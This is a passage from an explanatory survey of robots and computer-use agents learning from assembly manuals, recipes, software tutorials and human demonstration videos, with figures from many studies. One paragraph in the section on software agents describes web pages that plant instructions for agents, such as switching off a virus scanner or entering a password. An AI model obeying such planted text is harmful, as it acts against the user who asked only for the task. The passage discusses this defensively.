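Other groups use generated manuals instead of ones written by people. *ManualVLA* (2025) describes a robot model that takes a picture of the finished arrangement and writes its own instructions, which give the next object, its target position and an image of the intermediate result. *BrickCraft* (2026) uses generated step-by-step pictures to guide learned brick-assembly skills. This approach can give a robot instructions suited to its abilities, but someone has to supply the finished design.

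*FurnitureVLA* (2026) uses a two-armed robot for the insertion that people performed in Manual2Skill. The robot follows short written instructions such as "grasp, align, and insert a part". The parts start within 3 cm and 5° of their expected position and orientation, so the robot doesn't have to search for them.

### Robots that cook from recipes

The effect of language models is clearest with recipes, because the 2010 system often failed to parse their grammar. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT wrote a recipe for scrambled eggs and then rewrote it for a robot with very limited language abilities. The simplified steps were mostly easy for the robot's language system to interpret, and the remaining difficulties were in perception and motor control.

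Language models can also produce the formal descriptions that the Munich group derived with rules. *RecipeMasterLLM* (2025) turns a request such as "Serve me a drink" into a structured plan that lists the objects, the order of the actions and the abilities a robot needs. A robot without a suitable gripper could therefore reject the plan before starting.

In *Real-World Cooking Robot System from Recipes*, Kanazawa, Kawaharazuka and colleagues (2024) got a physical PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms, to cook from recipes that were new to it. A language model converted the recipe into actions the robot could perform. A conventional planner then filled in the steps between them, using a formal list of what must be true before each action and what changes afterwards.

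Kanazawa and colleagues also addressed the common recipe instruction to continue until the food reaches some state, such as until the butter melts. The pancake robots had avoided this problem by using a timer. Kanazawa's robot recognised these changes with its camera and a vision-language model adapted with a small amount of data. This is close to writing a success condition, except that the wording comes from the recipe and the model checks whether the food has reached the described state.

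Recipes are written for human cooks and can use verbs that match none of a robot's actions. *Robot Confirmation Generation and Action Planning Using Long-context Q-Former* (2025) gives the instruction "Grill the tomatoes in a pan and then put them on a plate". Its robot has one arm and twelve actions, including pick, pour, stir and turn on, but not grill, so a person or program has to break grilling down into placing the tomatoes, turning on the stove and waiting. *KitchenVLM* (2026) reports tests on the 867 cooking videos whose actions the robot's skills covered. On the physical arm, toy food replaced the ingredients, with an eggplant used as a potato and a sausage as cheese. These substitutions are reasonable in an experiment on planning, but they mean it can't test whether the food is cooked.

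*Perspective on Utilizing Foundation Models for Laboratory Automation in Materials Research* (2025) still described robot cooking as partial progress, and noted that many demonstration videos of such robots run faster than real time. Commercial kitchens have taken a simpler route, in which a person translates the recipe for the machine beforehand. A Chinese television report, 央视新闻's *当人工智能遇上人间烟火 解锁AI新“食”尚* (2026), features a cooking machine that works well because a chef in Nanjing spent a year entering more than 3,000 dishes into it as oil temperatures, stirring times and quantities.

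### Software tutorials turned into training data

A software agent operates a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Video tutorials are plentiful because people have spent years recording themselves using programs such as spreadsheets and photo editors. These recordings show what happened after each click, but they usually don't log the click itself.

An inverse dynamics model predicts the missing action aₜ from the screens before and after it, oₜ and oₜ₊₁. If the pointer rests on "File" and a menu appears in the next frame, the action was probably a click on "File". In *Watch and Learn* (2025), the model first learns from computer sessions with known screens and actions. It then labels the actions in tutorial videos from the web, and the resulting pairs of screens and actions can train an agent by behaviour cloning.

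*VideoAgentTrek* (2025) applied this idea on a large scale. Its pipeline selected usable screen footage, found when someone clicked or typed, and worked out details such as where they clicked and what they typed. It extracted 1.52 million steps from 39,000 YouTube videos, without anyone labelling the steps by hand.

Training on these steps raised the agent's success rate on OSWorld-Verified, a set of tasks in ordinary desktop programs, from 9.3% to 15.8%. This is a gain of 6.5 percentage points, or the 70% relative improvement that the paper reports. On AgentNetBench, which scores individual steps, accuracy rose from 64.1% to 69.3%. These results from October 2025 show how much tutorials helped one agent and don't indicate how well agents perform at the end of 2026.

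Written tutorials contain no screens to compare, so they need a different method. AgentTrek, a system from late 2024, had an agent follow the written steps on live websites while software recorded each screen and action. A second model then judged whether each attempt had achieved the task, and only attempts that passed became training data. TongUI, from 2025, collected articles and videos, used a vision-language model to convert them into sequences of actions, and then filtered the results.

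Replaying a tutorial filters out outdated instructions better than labelling an old video does. If a website has moved a button since someone wrote the instructions, the replay will probably fail and the example will drop out of the training data. An inverse dynamics model will label the old video correctly, and the agent will learn from those labels to look for the button in its old place. But replaying depends on the model that judges success. If that model misclassifies a half-completed form as a finished booking, the agent will learn to stop there.

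An agent can also look for a tutorial while it works, much as the Munich robot downloaded a recipe. *Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents* (2025) describes an agent that searches a collection of labelled tutorials, filters them and applies the relevant parts to its task. This should help the agent use unfamiliar programs without retraining.

### The same buttons and a different body

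For a software agent, the correspondence problem almost disappears. The person in the tutorial clicked "Save" with a mouse, and the agent can send the computer the same click. A keyboard shortcut would also work, so it may not matter if the agent guesses wrong about how the person saved the file. The agent needs the same version of the program, with the same menus and preferably in the same language, and its document has to be in the same state as in the tutorial. When one of these differs, the button is often missing, which is easy to notice. A renamed or repurposed button is worse, because the agent can press it and continue without noticing the mistake.

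A furniture manual describes the exact product and parts the robot has, so it fits the task more closely than the Munich robots' recipes did. But it leaves out most of what the robot's hands must do, because it is written for people, who already know how hard to push a dowel. Training on more manuals won't supply that information. The systems described above got it from prepared grasping routines, exact 3D models, force sensors or a person standing next to the robot.

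Mistakes are also harder to undo for a robot, which may split a board by pushing a dowel into the wrong hole. A software agent can try a tutorial many times because engineers can restore its virtual computer to an earlier state after each failed attempt.

Robots and software agents both have to keep their user's goal separate from any other instructions on a page. The Munich group dealt with this by taking text from only two websites, but an agent that searches the open web lacks this protection. A page about recovering deleted photographs may correctly describe which menu to open, but also contain instructions to install a toolbar, switch off the virus scanner or enter a password. Some of these instructions are advertising, and an attacker may have planted others for agents to find. The user asked only for the photographs, so the agent should use the page as information about how to recover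 them, and check with the user before taking a step that serves another purpose.

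## Cooking videos parsed into grasps and actions

A recipe that calls for a sliced lemon does not explain how to hold the knife or steady the fruit. A cooking video shows both, but a robot can learn from it only if it can pick out the hands, the knife and the lemon. Most early robots that learned by observation worked in laboratories where depth cameras, motion sensors or coloured markers made the hands and objects easy to find. *Robot Learning Manipulation Action Plans by "Watching" Unconstrained Videos* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2015) used ordinary YouTube clips instead.

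The team, from the University of Maryland and the Australian research centre NICTA, wanted to turn each clip into short commands such as Cut(Knife, Lemon). These commands would rely on routines the robot already had, as did the plans that the Munich group translated from web pages, but the program had to derive them from video instead of text.

### From a clip to a verb

Detection software first proposed up to two hands and some likely objects in each frame, and the program assigned each object to the nearer hand. It then shrank the image patches showing the hands and objects to 32 × 32 pixels and passed them to two convolutional neural networks, a kind of image classifier. One network classified each hand's grasp as one of six types, and the other classified each object as one of 48 kinds, such as apple, blender, whisk and yogurt.

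Each network produced a probability for each class, adding up to 1. The program summed each class's probabilities over a clip's frames and rescaled the totals. If a knife looks like a spatula in a few blurred frames, the clear frames outweigh them.

The program didn't try to recognise the action itself from the video. People cut, stir and pour in so many different ways that this was difficult, so Yang and colleagues had the program guess the verb from the objects. It considered ten verbs, including cut, pour, stir and peel. To find out which verb usually goes with a given pair of objects, the team took word statistics from Gigaword, a large collection of English news text. The program then combined these statistics with its beliefs about the objects:

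P(Action) = Σ P(Action | O₁, O₂) · P(O₁) · P(O₂)

O₁ and O₂ are the two objects, and the sum runs over all possible pairs. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the first object is either a knife with probability 0.8 or a spatula with probability 0.2, the second is either a lemon with probability 0.7 or a bowl with probability 0.3, and the only verbs are "cut" and "stir".

| Pair | P(O₁) · P(O₂) | P(Cut given the pair) | Product |
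|---|---|---|---|
| Knife, lemon | 0.56 | 0.9 | 0.504 |
| Knife, bowl | 0.24 | 0.6 | 0.144 |
| Spatula, lemon | 0.14 | 0.3 | 0.042 |
| Spatula, bowl | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.006 |

The products add up to 0.696 for "cut", which leaves 0.304 for "stir", so the program chooses "cut".

This works as long as people use tools in the usual way. If a cook uses the knife to scrape lemon slices off a board, the program will probably still choose "cut", because the formula doesn't include the knife's motion.

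### Power grasps and precision grasps

Three of the six hand classes were power grasps, which hold an object firmly enough to apply force, as when a cook grips a knife to cut. Two were precision grasps, for delicate work such as pinching a needle, and the sixth was a hand at rest. The classes were coarse, since a 2013 survey had found 33 valid types of human grasp.

A robot needs to know the grasp type because the same object can require different grasps for different jobs. Yang and colleagues give the example of a humanoid with a two-fingered gripper on one arm and a suction cup on the other. If the person in the video uses a power grasp, the robot should choose the suction cup, which they expect to hold the object more stably. If the person uses a precision grasp, the robot should choose the gripper.

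This partly solves the correspondence problem. The program discards the positions of the person's five fingers, which neither end effector could copy, and keeps the general purpose of the grasp. But a designer still has to decide which end effector to use for each grasp, and the suggested pairing looks doubtful for the team's own test clips. Most of the power grasps in those clips were on the handles of knives, tongs, brushes and similar tools, which have very little surface for a suction cup to hold.

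Grasps can also help divide a long video into steps. In Robohub's *Teaching a robot to ‘cook’ by showing it YouTube videos* (2015), the same four researchers explain that the important moments are when contact occurs, such as when the hand grasps the knife or the knife touches the cucumber. These moments are hard to find in video, but the hand's pose helps predict them. The published test used clips that were already short, and the team left automatic division for future work.

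### The manipulation action grammar

At this point the program had two hands, two grasps, two objects and a verb. It still needed to work out how they fit together, and for this the team used a grammar like those that linguists use for sentences. Its two main rules are:

- A hand phrase is a hand followed by an action phrase, or a hand phrase followed by an action phrase.
- An action phrase is a grasp followed by an object, an action followed by an object, or an action followed by a hand phrase.

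Because each kind of phrase can contain the other, a few rules can describe quite complicated actions. For the lemon clip, the structure is:

[left hand [power grasp, knife]] [cut [right hand [precision grasp, lemon]]]

Working backwards through this structure gives the robot three commands: grasp the knife with a power grasp in the left hand, grasp the lemon with a precision grasp in the right, then perform Cut(Knife, Lemon).

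The grammar is probabilistic, so each rule has a probability. The team made all the alternatives within a main rule equally likely and took the probabilities of the grasps, objects and verbs from the earlier steps. The probability of a whole structure is the product of the probabilities of the rules, grasps, objects and verbs in it. A Viterbi parser finds the most probable structure by building it up from smaller pieces and keeping only the most probable version of each piece, so it doesn't have to list every possibility.

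Since the alternatives are equally likely, two structures of the same shape differ only in the probabilities of their labels, so the parser picks the most probable label for each position. It can arrange the labels but cannot detect when one makes no sense next to the others.

### Twelve clips and a block of tofu

The videos came from YouCook, a public collection of 88 YouTube cooking videos. Yang and colleagues kept 12 clips for testing, each showing one typical kitchen action, and trained on the rest. To train the grasp network, they manually labelled 1,525 images of hands.

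On the test clips, the program recognised 79% of the objects, 91% of the grasps and 83% of the verbs. A command counted as correct only if every part of it was right, and 68% of the commands passed. That was 23 commands out of 34, with six of the 12 clips entirely correct. The 68% includes the commands for grasping. Of the 12 commands for the main action, seven were correct and these five were wrong:

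| Action in the clip | Program's command |
|---|---|
| Cut(Knife, Tofu) | Cut(Knife, Bowl) |
| Blend(Blender, Bowl) | Pour(Bowl, Bowl) |
| Grip(Tongs, Chicken) | Cut(Chicken, Chicken) |
| Spread(Spreader, Bread) | Spread(Spreader, Bowl) |
| Sprinkle(Pepper, Bowl) | Sprinkle(Pepper, Pepper) |

The tofu error happened because tofu was not among the 48 objects. The network had no "something else" option, so it had to divide all the probability among the objects it had been trained on, and "bowl" scored highest. The verb was still correct, presumably because a knife implies cutting almost regardless of the other object. The grammar then accepted Cut(Knife, Bowl) because it has the same structure as Cut(Knife, Lemon), so a robot following these commands would grasp a bowl and try to cut it.

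In the chicken clip, the program misidentified the tongs as chicken. This also led it to the wrong verb, because the word statistics favoured "cut" when both objects were chicken. The program could not have labelled the blender clip correctly, because "blend" was not one of its ten verbs.

The team recognised that its grammar dealt only with structure. In a follow-up, *Learning the Semantics of Manipulation Action* (2015), Yang, Aloimonos and colleagues gave each action a meaning in formal logic, so that a program could infer things that a video didn't show.

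The 2015 test compared the program's commands with the correct ones and involved no robot. In a press release titled *Robots Learn to Use Kitchen Tools by Watching YouTube Videos*, however, the University of Maryland described robots that learn the "intricate grasping and manipulation movements required for cooking" and offered journalists a chance to film robots picking up utensils and pouring ingredients. The paper gives no success rate for robots doing either task.

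In the release, Aloimonos contrasts the work with earlier attempts to copy movements: "Instead, we try to copy the goals." The commands do this only in part. Cut(Knife, Lemon) leaves out the details of the cook's movements, but also the result, such as whether the lemon should end up in halves or ten slices. A robot would need another source for its success condition.

### From annotated videos to robot arms

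Zhang and Nikolaidis (2019), in *Robot Learning and Execution of Collaborative Manipulation Plans from YouTube Cooking Videos*, got robots to carry out a plan taken from a cooking video. Their system handled full-length videos, including ones in which two people cook together. Someone had to supply the name of each object and a box around it, though the researchers expected object-detection software to take over this job.

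The system tracked the hands and split the video where their movement changed. It then matched hands to objects by checking which bounding boxes overlapped. It recorded a collaboration when one person's tool was acting on something another person held, and a handover when an object passed from one person's hand to another's.

Zhang and Nikolaidis also guessed the verb from word statistics, but used recipes as well as general text. In their figures, "onion" is about twice as likely to occur with "stir" (0.029) as with "cut" (0.015), but "knife" is far more likely to occur with "cut" (0.036) than with "stir" (0.0002). If the two verbs are equally common, multiplying these probabilities makes "cut" about 93 times as likely as "stir" for a knife and an onion together.

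They then tested this guess on 100 YouTube videos with labelled objects and actions. Averaged over the verbs, 49% of the system's answers were right, and it found 50% of the actions. It recognised 82% of the cutting, which is easy to infer from the knife, but only 29% of the sprinkling. It labelled more than half of the sprinkling as stirring, because bowls and pots made stirring the likelier guess. The verbs and texts differed from those in the Maryland experiment, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Still, the system got about half the verbs wrong even with the correct objects, which suggests that the 83% on 12 clips made the method look better than it is.

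The full system produced 48 action descriptions for two longer videos, and 30 of them were correct. Most of the 18 errors came from matching a hand or an object to the wrong thing, often because something was hidden or unlabelled. Only three came from choosing the wrong verb. The assumption that each tool is used for its usual purpose failed in one scene, where a woman cut a patty with a cup.

For the demonstration, the researchers chose a video they call "easy", on which the system had made no mistakes. Two simulated arms carried out the whole plan, and then a physical arm did so with a person. The program broke each action into up to four kinds of movement. To move food with a spoon, for example, the arm grasps the spoon, brings it to the food, scoops, carries the food to the bowl, tips it out and puts the spoon back. People had prepared these movements in advance, and the robot performed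 them without checking the results, so it would have kept scooping even if it had dropped the spoon.

People can read a plan in this form, and *Learning by Watching* (2024), a review of robot learning from video, describes such action trees as easier to interpret than neural network models. Someone who notices a mistake such as Cut(Knife, Bowl) in the plan can stop the robot before it picks up the knife.

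### The functional object-oriented network

These systems turned each video into its own plan, but a video often starts with some of the work already done. The presenter may have a plate of chopped onion ready, while the robot has a whole onion. A group at the University of South Florida dealt with this by combining many videos into a functional object-oriented network (FOON), a large diagram of how kitchen actions change objects.

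The basic piece of the diagram is a functional unit. *Functional Object-Oriented Network for Manipulation Learning* (Paulius, Huang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates one with a tomato. A whole tomato and a clean knife go into the action "chop", and a chopped tomato and a dirty knife come out. If another unit takes a chopped tomato as input, the program can connect the two units, even if they come from different videos.

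To plan a dish, the program searches backwards from the finished dish. It looks for a unit that produces the dish and checks whether the kitchen contains everything that unit needs. Anything missing becomes a new goal, and the search continues until it reaches objects the robot has. The resulting plan may combine the sauce from one video with the meat from another.

This brings the plan closer to a statement of the goal. "Chopped tomato" is a condition the robot could check by looking at the tomato, whereas Cut(Knife, Tomato) only names an action. The network got these conditions from five volunteers, who labelled the objects, their states and the actions in the first 60 videos because recognising them automatically was too difficult. Paulius, Jelodar and Sun (2018), in *Functional Object-Oriented Network*, call the labelling very time-intensive.

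They also applied each label to similar objects, to get more use out of it. If the network contains a way to chop kale but none for lettuce, the program copies the unit and substitutes lettuce. It measured similarity with WordNet, which the Munich group also used. At the most detailed level, this increased the number of actions in the network from 984 to 6,942 without any new videos. The risk is that two foods with similar meanings can need different handling.

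Sun (2018), in *AI Meets Physical World*, describes a network built from more than 200 videos and an experiment that used 337. Paulius, Agostini and Lee (2022), in *Long-Horizon Planning and Execution with Functional Object-Oriented Networks*, describe the network's concepts as "too abstract for execution". They converted each functional unit into a planning problem, with the objects' states before the action as the starting point and their states afterwards as the goal. A standard planner then looked for a sequence of the robot's own skills that led from one to the other. For instance, the robot has to pick up the bottle before pouring a drink, a step the recipe doesn't need to include. The robot carried out these plans in a simulator.

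### What the commands left out

These systems all kept the objects and the order of the steps, but lost most of the information about how to perform a step. The Maryland system also kept the type of grasp. Zhang and Nikolaidis dropped it, though they suggested that it could help match hands to objects.

Some of that information was hard to recover from the videos. The Florida group considered motion data from 2D video insufficient for generating 3D movements, so it recorded people with six motion-capture cameras. To collect force data, Sun's laboratory recorded 20 people performing everyday tasks in about 3,000 trials. A neural network trained on the pouring data used the force on the cup to control how fast to tilt it. The network still worked when the cup, container or contents changed, but its performance began to drop when more than one of these changed.

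In *Chain-of-Modality*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) measured how much difference such signals make to newer models. They filmed people doing tasks such as opening a bottle and inserting a plug, and recorded muscle activity with an armband or sound with a microphone. A vision-language model then wrote out the steps, including details such as how hard to push. It never got a complete plan exactly right from images alone. It did so 60% of the time when it worked through the force or sound, the finger positions and the images one after another, but only 17% of the time when it received everything at once. For the plug, the resulting program used a force setting of 20 to turn the plug in the gripper and 100 to push it in. The models were Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o. With images alone, newer models would still have to guess forces, though general knowledge may make their guesses better.

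The commands also omitted how long a step should last and why the cook did it. Cut(Knife, Lemon) is the same command whether the cook wants to squeeze the lemon or decorate a plate with it. The Florida network partly records the purpose, since a later unit may require lemon juice or lemon slices, but only if a volunteer recorded that difference.

Large neural networks have since replaced the grammar and the word statistics. Some systems, such as the one in *Learning Human-Intention Priors from Large-Scale Human Demonstrations for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), train directly on human hand motion without first turning the video into words. Others still use steps made of a verb and objects. In *KitchenVLM*, a multimodal language model extracts such steps from a cooking video, and a fixed table maps each verb to one of the robot's skills.

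The KitchenVLM experiments show that recognising objects and actions correctly is not enough for a robot to complete a task. The system's first plans came from steps that people had written out for the test videos, so it did not have to recognise anything. A physical arm tried three of these plans ten times each and failed all 30 times. In one task, the person put food into an open pot, but the robot's pot had a lid, and the food landed on top of it. In another, the annotators had listed putting an item down before picking it up. In the third, the person made a sandwich with slices of tomato, but the robot stacked a whole tomato, and the top slice of bread fell off.

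The system then compared pictures from the failed attempts with frames from the human video and rewrote the plans. It found the necessary correction every time for the first two tasks and 15 out of 30 times for the sandwich. Without the video frames, none of the 30 corrections for the sandwich included cutting the tomato, because the written steps did not include the fact that it was sliced.

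## Human videos added to a robot's training data

The cooking-video systems reduced each video to verbs and objects, losing most of the information about movement. If software can track a person's hands in a video, a robot's network can train on the movement itself. Researchers can then add the video to the training data as another demonstration, treating the person as another type of robot.

People can record demonstrations much faster with their own hands than by steering a robot. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) cites EgoMimic, an earlier system for which people recorded 1,400 demonstrations an hour by hand and 135 by teleoperation. A policy trained on two hours of robot data plus one hour of human data scored 128 points, compared with 74 for a policy trained on three hours of robot data.

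Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested whether a robot could learn something from human videos that was missing from its robot data. Most of the team worked at the robotics company Physical Intelligence. They used the videos only for training, not while the robot did the task.

### The hand as an end effector

The people in the videos wore a camera on the head and one on each wrist, roughly where the robot has its cameras. Software reconstructed the head's movement through the room and the 3D positions of 17 points on each hand.

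The robot's actions are a short series of target poses for each end effector, measured from its current pose. To get the same kind of series from a person, the team fitted a coordinate frame to the palm, middle finger and ring finger, and treated this frame as the end effector. If the frame moves 10 cm forward and turns 20°, it gets the same label as a gripper making that movement. The team used the movement of the person's head in place of the movement of the robot's wheeled base.

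The labels leave out the grip because it is hard to estimate from video how far open a hand is while it holds something. The robot therefore learned when to open and close its gripper from robot data only.

People also added text labels for short stretches of each video, such as "pick up the spice bottle". The team trained the network on both human and robot data to predict the next subtask in words from the images and the overall command, and to predict the next movements from the images and the subtask. The team did nothing further to make the human data resemble the robot data.

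The experiments started with π0.5, a vision-language-action model already trained on a large and varied collection of robot data. In the final round of training, called fine-tuning, half the data was human video of the new task and half was robot data from the most similar task available. The human video totaled 14 hours across four tasks.

### White eggs and brown eggs

In each of the four tests, one element of the task had appeared only in the human videos.

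| Test | Shown only in human videos | Robot data only | Human videos added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a spice rack | The kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | Some of the objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | Sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

The spice rack and dresser figures are the share of attempts in which every object ended up in the right place. The table figures are the average score for putting nine items in the correct bin, and the egg figures are sorting accuracy. Each result comes from 20 to 40 attempts, so the sizes of these gains are rough. With 20 attempts, the improvement on the dresser would be from five successes to ten.

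The egg test is the most interesting because the goal itself was new. The robot had to sort six white and six brown eggs from a bowl into two six-egg cartons, with white eggs in the left carton and brown eggs in the right. The robot data showed eggs being placed in cartons, but never sorted by colour. A policy trained only on this data scored 57%, close to the 50% expected from random placement.

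Adding five hours of video of people sorting eggs to the training data raised the robot's sorting accuracy from 57% to 78%, and the robot put four more eggs in the correct carton on average. If it had placed all 12 eggs both with and without the videos, the gain in accuracy would have added only about 2.5 eggs, so the videos probably also helped it pack more eggs.

The robot data had taught the arm to pick up and place an egg, and the human videos added the rule for where each colour goes. Nobody wrote a reward function for colour, and nobody sorted eggs by teleoperation. The robot did this task without generating subtasks in words, so the network must have learned the rule by predicting movements. In effect, it learned that a brown egg in the gripper is followed by a movement to the right.

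This is a narrow form of the goal. Brown eggs always went to the right, so the test cannot show whether the robot would follow the colours if someone swapped the cartons. About one egg in five went into the wrong carton. A programmer with a working colour detector could write this rule in a line of code, so the method would be more useful for rules that are easy to demonstrate but hard to code.

For the spice rack and the dresser, the team tested whether the videos helped the robot choose subtasks or carry them out, and found that they helped with both. When human data was used only to train the choice of subtasks, the robot sometimes responded to "pick up the spice bottle" by picking up a bottle that was already on the tray. When it was used only to train the movements, the robot kept generating "pick up spice bottle" long after it had picked up the bottle.

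### Pre-training on varied robot data

Kareer and colleagues repeated the tests with six starting models. One had no robot training. Four had trained on 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the available combinations of scene and task, recorded on the types of robot used in the tests. The last had trained on all of these combinations and on data from other kinds of robot.

Human videos did not help the models with 0% or 25%. They clearly helped at 75% and 100%, and helped more when the model had also trained on other robots. On the dresser, they did not help up to the 50% model and may have done some harm.

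The egg-sorting task again gives the clearest evidence. With robot data only, sorting accuracy levelled off however varied the earlier training was, because none of that data involved sorting. Once human videos were added, accuracy rose sharply as the earlier training became more varied. The varied robot data seems to have made the network better at learning the sorting rule from people. A model trained on fewer combinations had presumably also seen less data, so the experiment may not fully separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

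The team's explanation is that varied training leads the network to represent a hand above an egg and a gripper above an egg similarly, so what it learns from one carries over to the other. To check this, they passed human and robot images through each fine-tuned model, averaged 200 of its output vectors for each image, and plotted the averages with t-SNE, a method that places similar vectors close together on a flat map. Without robot pre-training, the human and robot points formed separate groups, which overlapped more as pre-training became more varied. This fits the explanation, but it is a correlation, and t-SNE maps can distort distances.

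Human video also had much the same effect as data from an unfamiliar robot. For clearing the table, the team collected 400 demonstrations on a different arm, a UR5. Both these and the human videos helped, but neither helped as much as data from the robot that would do the job. In a direct comparison, training on human data alone gave a score of 25%, compared with 65% for data from the target robot. For the eggs and the dresser, human data was nearly as good as a comparable amount of data from the target robot.

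The 14 hours of video replaced some new teleoperation data, but the method also depended on a very large amount collected earlier. This approach is practical for a company that already has that data.

### Thirty minutes of video and no robot data

*HumanEgo* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) used no robot data. A person wears Aria glasses, which track the head and both hands, and films one task for about 30 minutes. The University of Maryland team includes Aloimonos, who worked on the 2015 system that parsed cooking videos.

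Software then removes the person's arm from each frame, fills in the background and draws a virtual gripper in its place. The thumb and index finger serve as the gripper's two jaws. Unlike the Physical Intelligence recipe, this method uses the hand to determine the grip, classifying it as open or closed by the distance between the two fingertips.

The network also receives the pose of each hand relative to each object. If O is the pose of a croissant and H the pose of the hand, both measured from the camera, the relative pose is

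O⁻¹ · H

Moving the camera multiplies both poses by the same transformation C, which cancels out:

(C·O)⁻¹ · (C·H) = O⁻¹ · H

A hand and a gripper that are each 10 cm above the croissant therefore give the same numbers from any viewpoint. This is a fixed, hand-designed solution to the correspondence problem, whereas Kareer and colleagues relied on a large network to find one.

The robot succeeded in 92.5% of attempts, averaged over four tasks with 40 attempts each. The tasks were putting a croissant on a plate, restacking three cups, turning a crank three full turns, and watering flowers by holding a spray head with one arm and opening the tap with the other. With 15 minutes of video per task, the average was 75%. An established imitation method trained on 30 minutes of teleoperation reached 51.2%.

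Part of that advantage came from the network, so the team also trained their own network on teleoperation data. On the croissant task, it reached 65% with 30 minutes of teleoperation data and 95% with 30 minutes of human video. Each human demonstration takes less time than a teleoperated one, and the human demonstrations covered more positions and routes.

Most of the improvement came from the relative poses. On the flower task, a network that received only ordinary images of the human hand succeeded 7.5% of the time. Using images of the robot itself, which have no mismatch in appearance, raised this only to 32.5%. Adding the relative poses to the images of the human hand raised it to 85%, and the full system reached 95%.

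These results are impressive for half an hour of filming, but they depend on strict conditions. Success drops sharply if software estimates the hand positions from a single camera. The system assumes that an object does not slip or turn in the hand once grasped. Its precision levels off at about 1 cm, and the team demonstrated it only on grippers with two parallel jaws. The network also trains on the specific task it will perform, so each new goal requires more filming and training.

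### Twenty thousand hours of video

*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used 20,854 hours of first-person video, most of it showing people at work in homes, shops, factories and other everyday places. Software converted the positions of 21 points on each human hand into angles for the 22 joints of the robot's hand. This gave labels for the fingers as well as the wrist. A version trained on wrist motion alone did poorly, often gripping tools too weakly or closing the hand too early.

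The team measured how well models predicted human hand movements in videos they had not trained on. The error L fell steadily with the amount of video D:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 · ln D

The paper defines D in hours, but the formula would then give a negative squared error above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible. The formula makes sense if D is in thousands of hours. Each doubling of the data lowers the error by about 0.002.

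The robot also improved with more video. Its average completion score, which gives partial credit, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000 on five difficult tasks, including separating one card from a deck and moving liquid with a syringe. The score showed no sign of levelling off.

The robot still needed demonstrations on its own body. It trained on 100 teleoperated demonstrations for each of four tasks and 20 for the fifth, rolling up a shirt. The strongest version also went through an intermediate round of training on 50 hours of human data and 4 hours of robot data, recorded with matching cameras and similar table-top scenes. After that round, it scored 0.88 on folding a shirt and 0.55 on unscrewing bottles with a single robot demonstration, though it also received 100 matched human demonstrations for each object. Models failed when their training left out either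 the large video collection or the matched data.

In this system, the robot mainly learned how hands move from the large video collection. The goals of the five tasks came from robot demonstrations and a written instruction.

### Later results that disagree

In November 2026, Park, Jung and colleagues at the Korean university KAIST and the company RLWRLD found that simply mixing human and robot data can make a robot worse (*Human-to-Robot Transfer via Bridging Representation and Action Space in VLAs*). They started from a model already trained on robot data and used an arm with a fingered hand. They tested it on objects and skills that appeared only in human demonstrations, scoring it from 0 to 100 with partial credit.

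| Training data and method | New objects | Opening and closing |
|---|---|---|
| Robot data only | 12.0 | 0.0 |
| Human data only | 29.1 | 29.0 |
| Both, simply mixed | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| Both, with added alignment | 51.8 | 62.7 |

Mixing in human videos also lowered the score for picking up and placing a doll, a task the robot data did cover, from 55.0 to 18.0.

The added alignment has two parts. First, the network learns to estimate the positions of the wrist and fingertips from its internal representation of an image, whether the image shows a human or a robot hand. This encourages it to represent the two alike. Second, a separate network compresses human and robot movements into a shared code, and different decoders turn the code back into human-style or robot-style movement. The team ran the robot with the human-style decoder, which moved the hand at 7.4 cm per second. It scored about as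 well as a policy trained on teleoperation of the same tasks, which moved the hand at 2.5 cm per second.

This result is compatible with the Physical Intelligence finding, in which some models also gained nothing from human video. Park and colleagues did not vary the robot data used to pre-train their starting model. Mixing may have failed because that data had too little variety, because fingers are harder to control, or because of errors in reconstructing the human hands. The result does show that pre-training on robot data does not guarantee that mixing will work.

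*EgoWAM* (2026) also reports that behaviour cloning on mixed human and robot data produced separate representations for humans and robots. The representations were more alike in world-action models, which predict how the scene will change as well as what the robot should do.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Embodiment Causal Transfer from Human Videos to Robot Manipulation*, object to the use of hand movements altogether. They consider human motion unsuitable as direct training for robot actions, because the two bodies differ too much, and propose transferring the conditions that make an action work. To put a bowl in a drawer, for example, the robot must have an effective grasp, carry out the transport motion and have access to the drawer:

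bowl carried = transport motion AND effective grasp

bowl in drawer = bowl carried AND drawer accessible

If the grasp fails, the bowl stays where it is whether or not the drawer is accessible, so the program can leave the drawer out of its description of that moment. The program sends only the relevant conditions to the robot's model as text, and the model generates the movements.

The idea is sensible, but there is little evidence that human video helps. In simulation, the system succeeded 94.0% of the time with human-video pre-training and 92.8% without it. The unmodified robot model reached 92.9%, which left little room for improvement. People defined the variables and their logical relations in advance, and the robot learned to recognise them from labelled robot demonstrations. The experiments did not compare this approach with training on hand movements, so they don't settle the objection.

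### Staged demonstrations and everyday video

The Physical Intelligence team set up its tests so that the match assumption held, which makes the assumption easy to overlook. They told people to repeat each task in full, as a teleoperator would, and to keep their hands in view of the camera. For the spice rack and the dresser, people filmed in the same rooms where the robot would work. The robot already had data on a similar task, and the tasks allowed a gripper to follow roughly the path of a palm. Ordinary internet video may not meet any of these conditions. For example, a cook may reach for the salt while talking, turn away from the camera and stir with a hand hidden behind the pot.

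Li, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?*, measured the effect of dropping some of these conditions. They used 28 hours of video of people cooking naturally. Four or five extra cameras had filmed each scene, which gave accurate hand positions for unstaged movements. They added the videos to a small set of robot demonstrations, 150 for each of six tasks.

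Adding human videos raised average success from 12.0% to 41.5% when the network had separate parts for human and robot movements, but only to 17.5% when the same layers processed both. The separate parts matter because a person and a robot may move quite differently when they see the same bowl, and a fully shared network has to predict the same movement for both.

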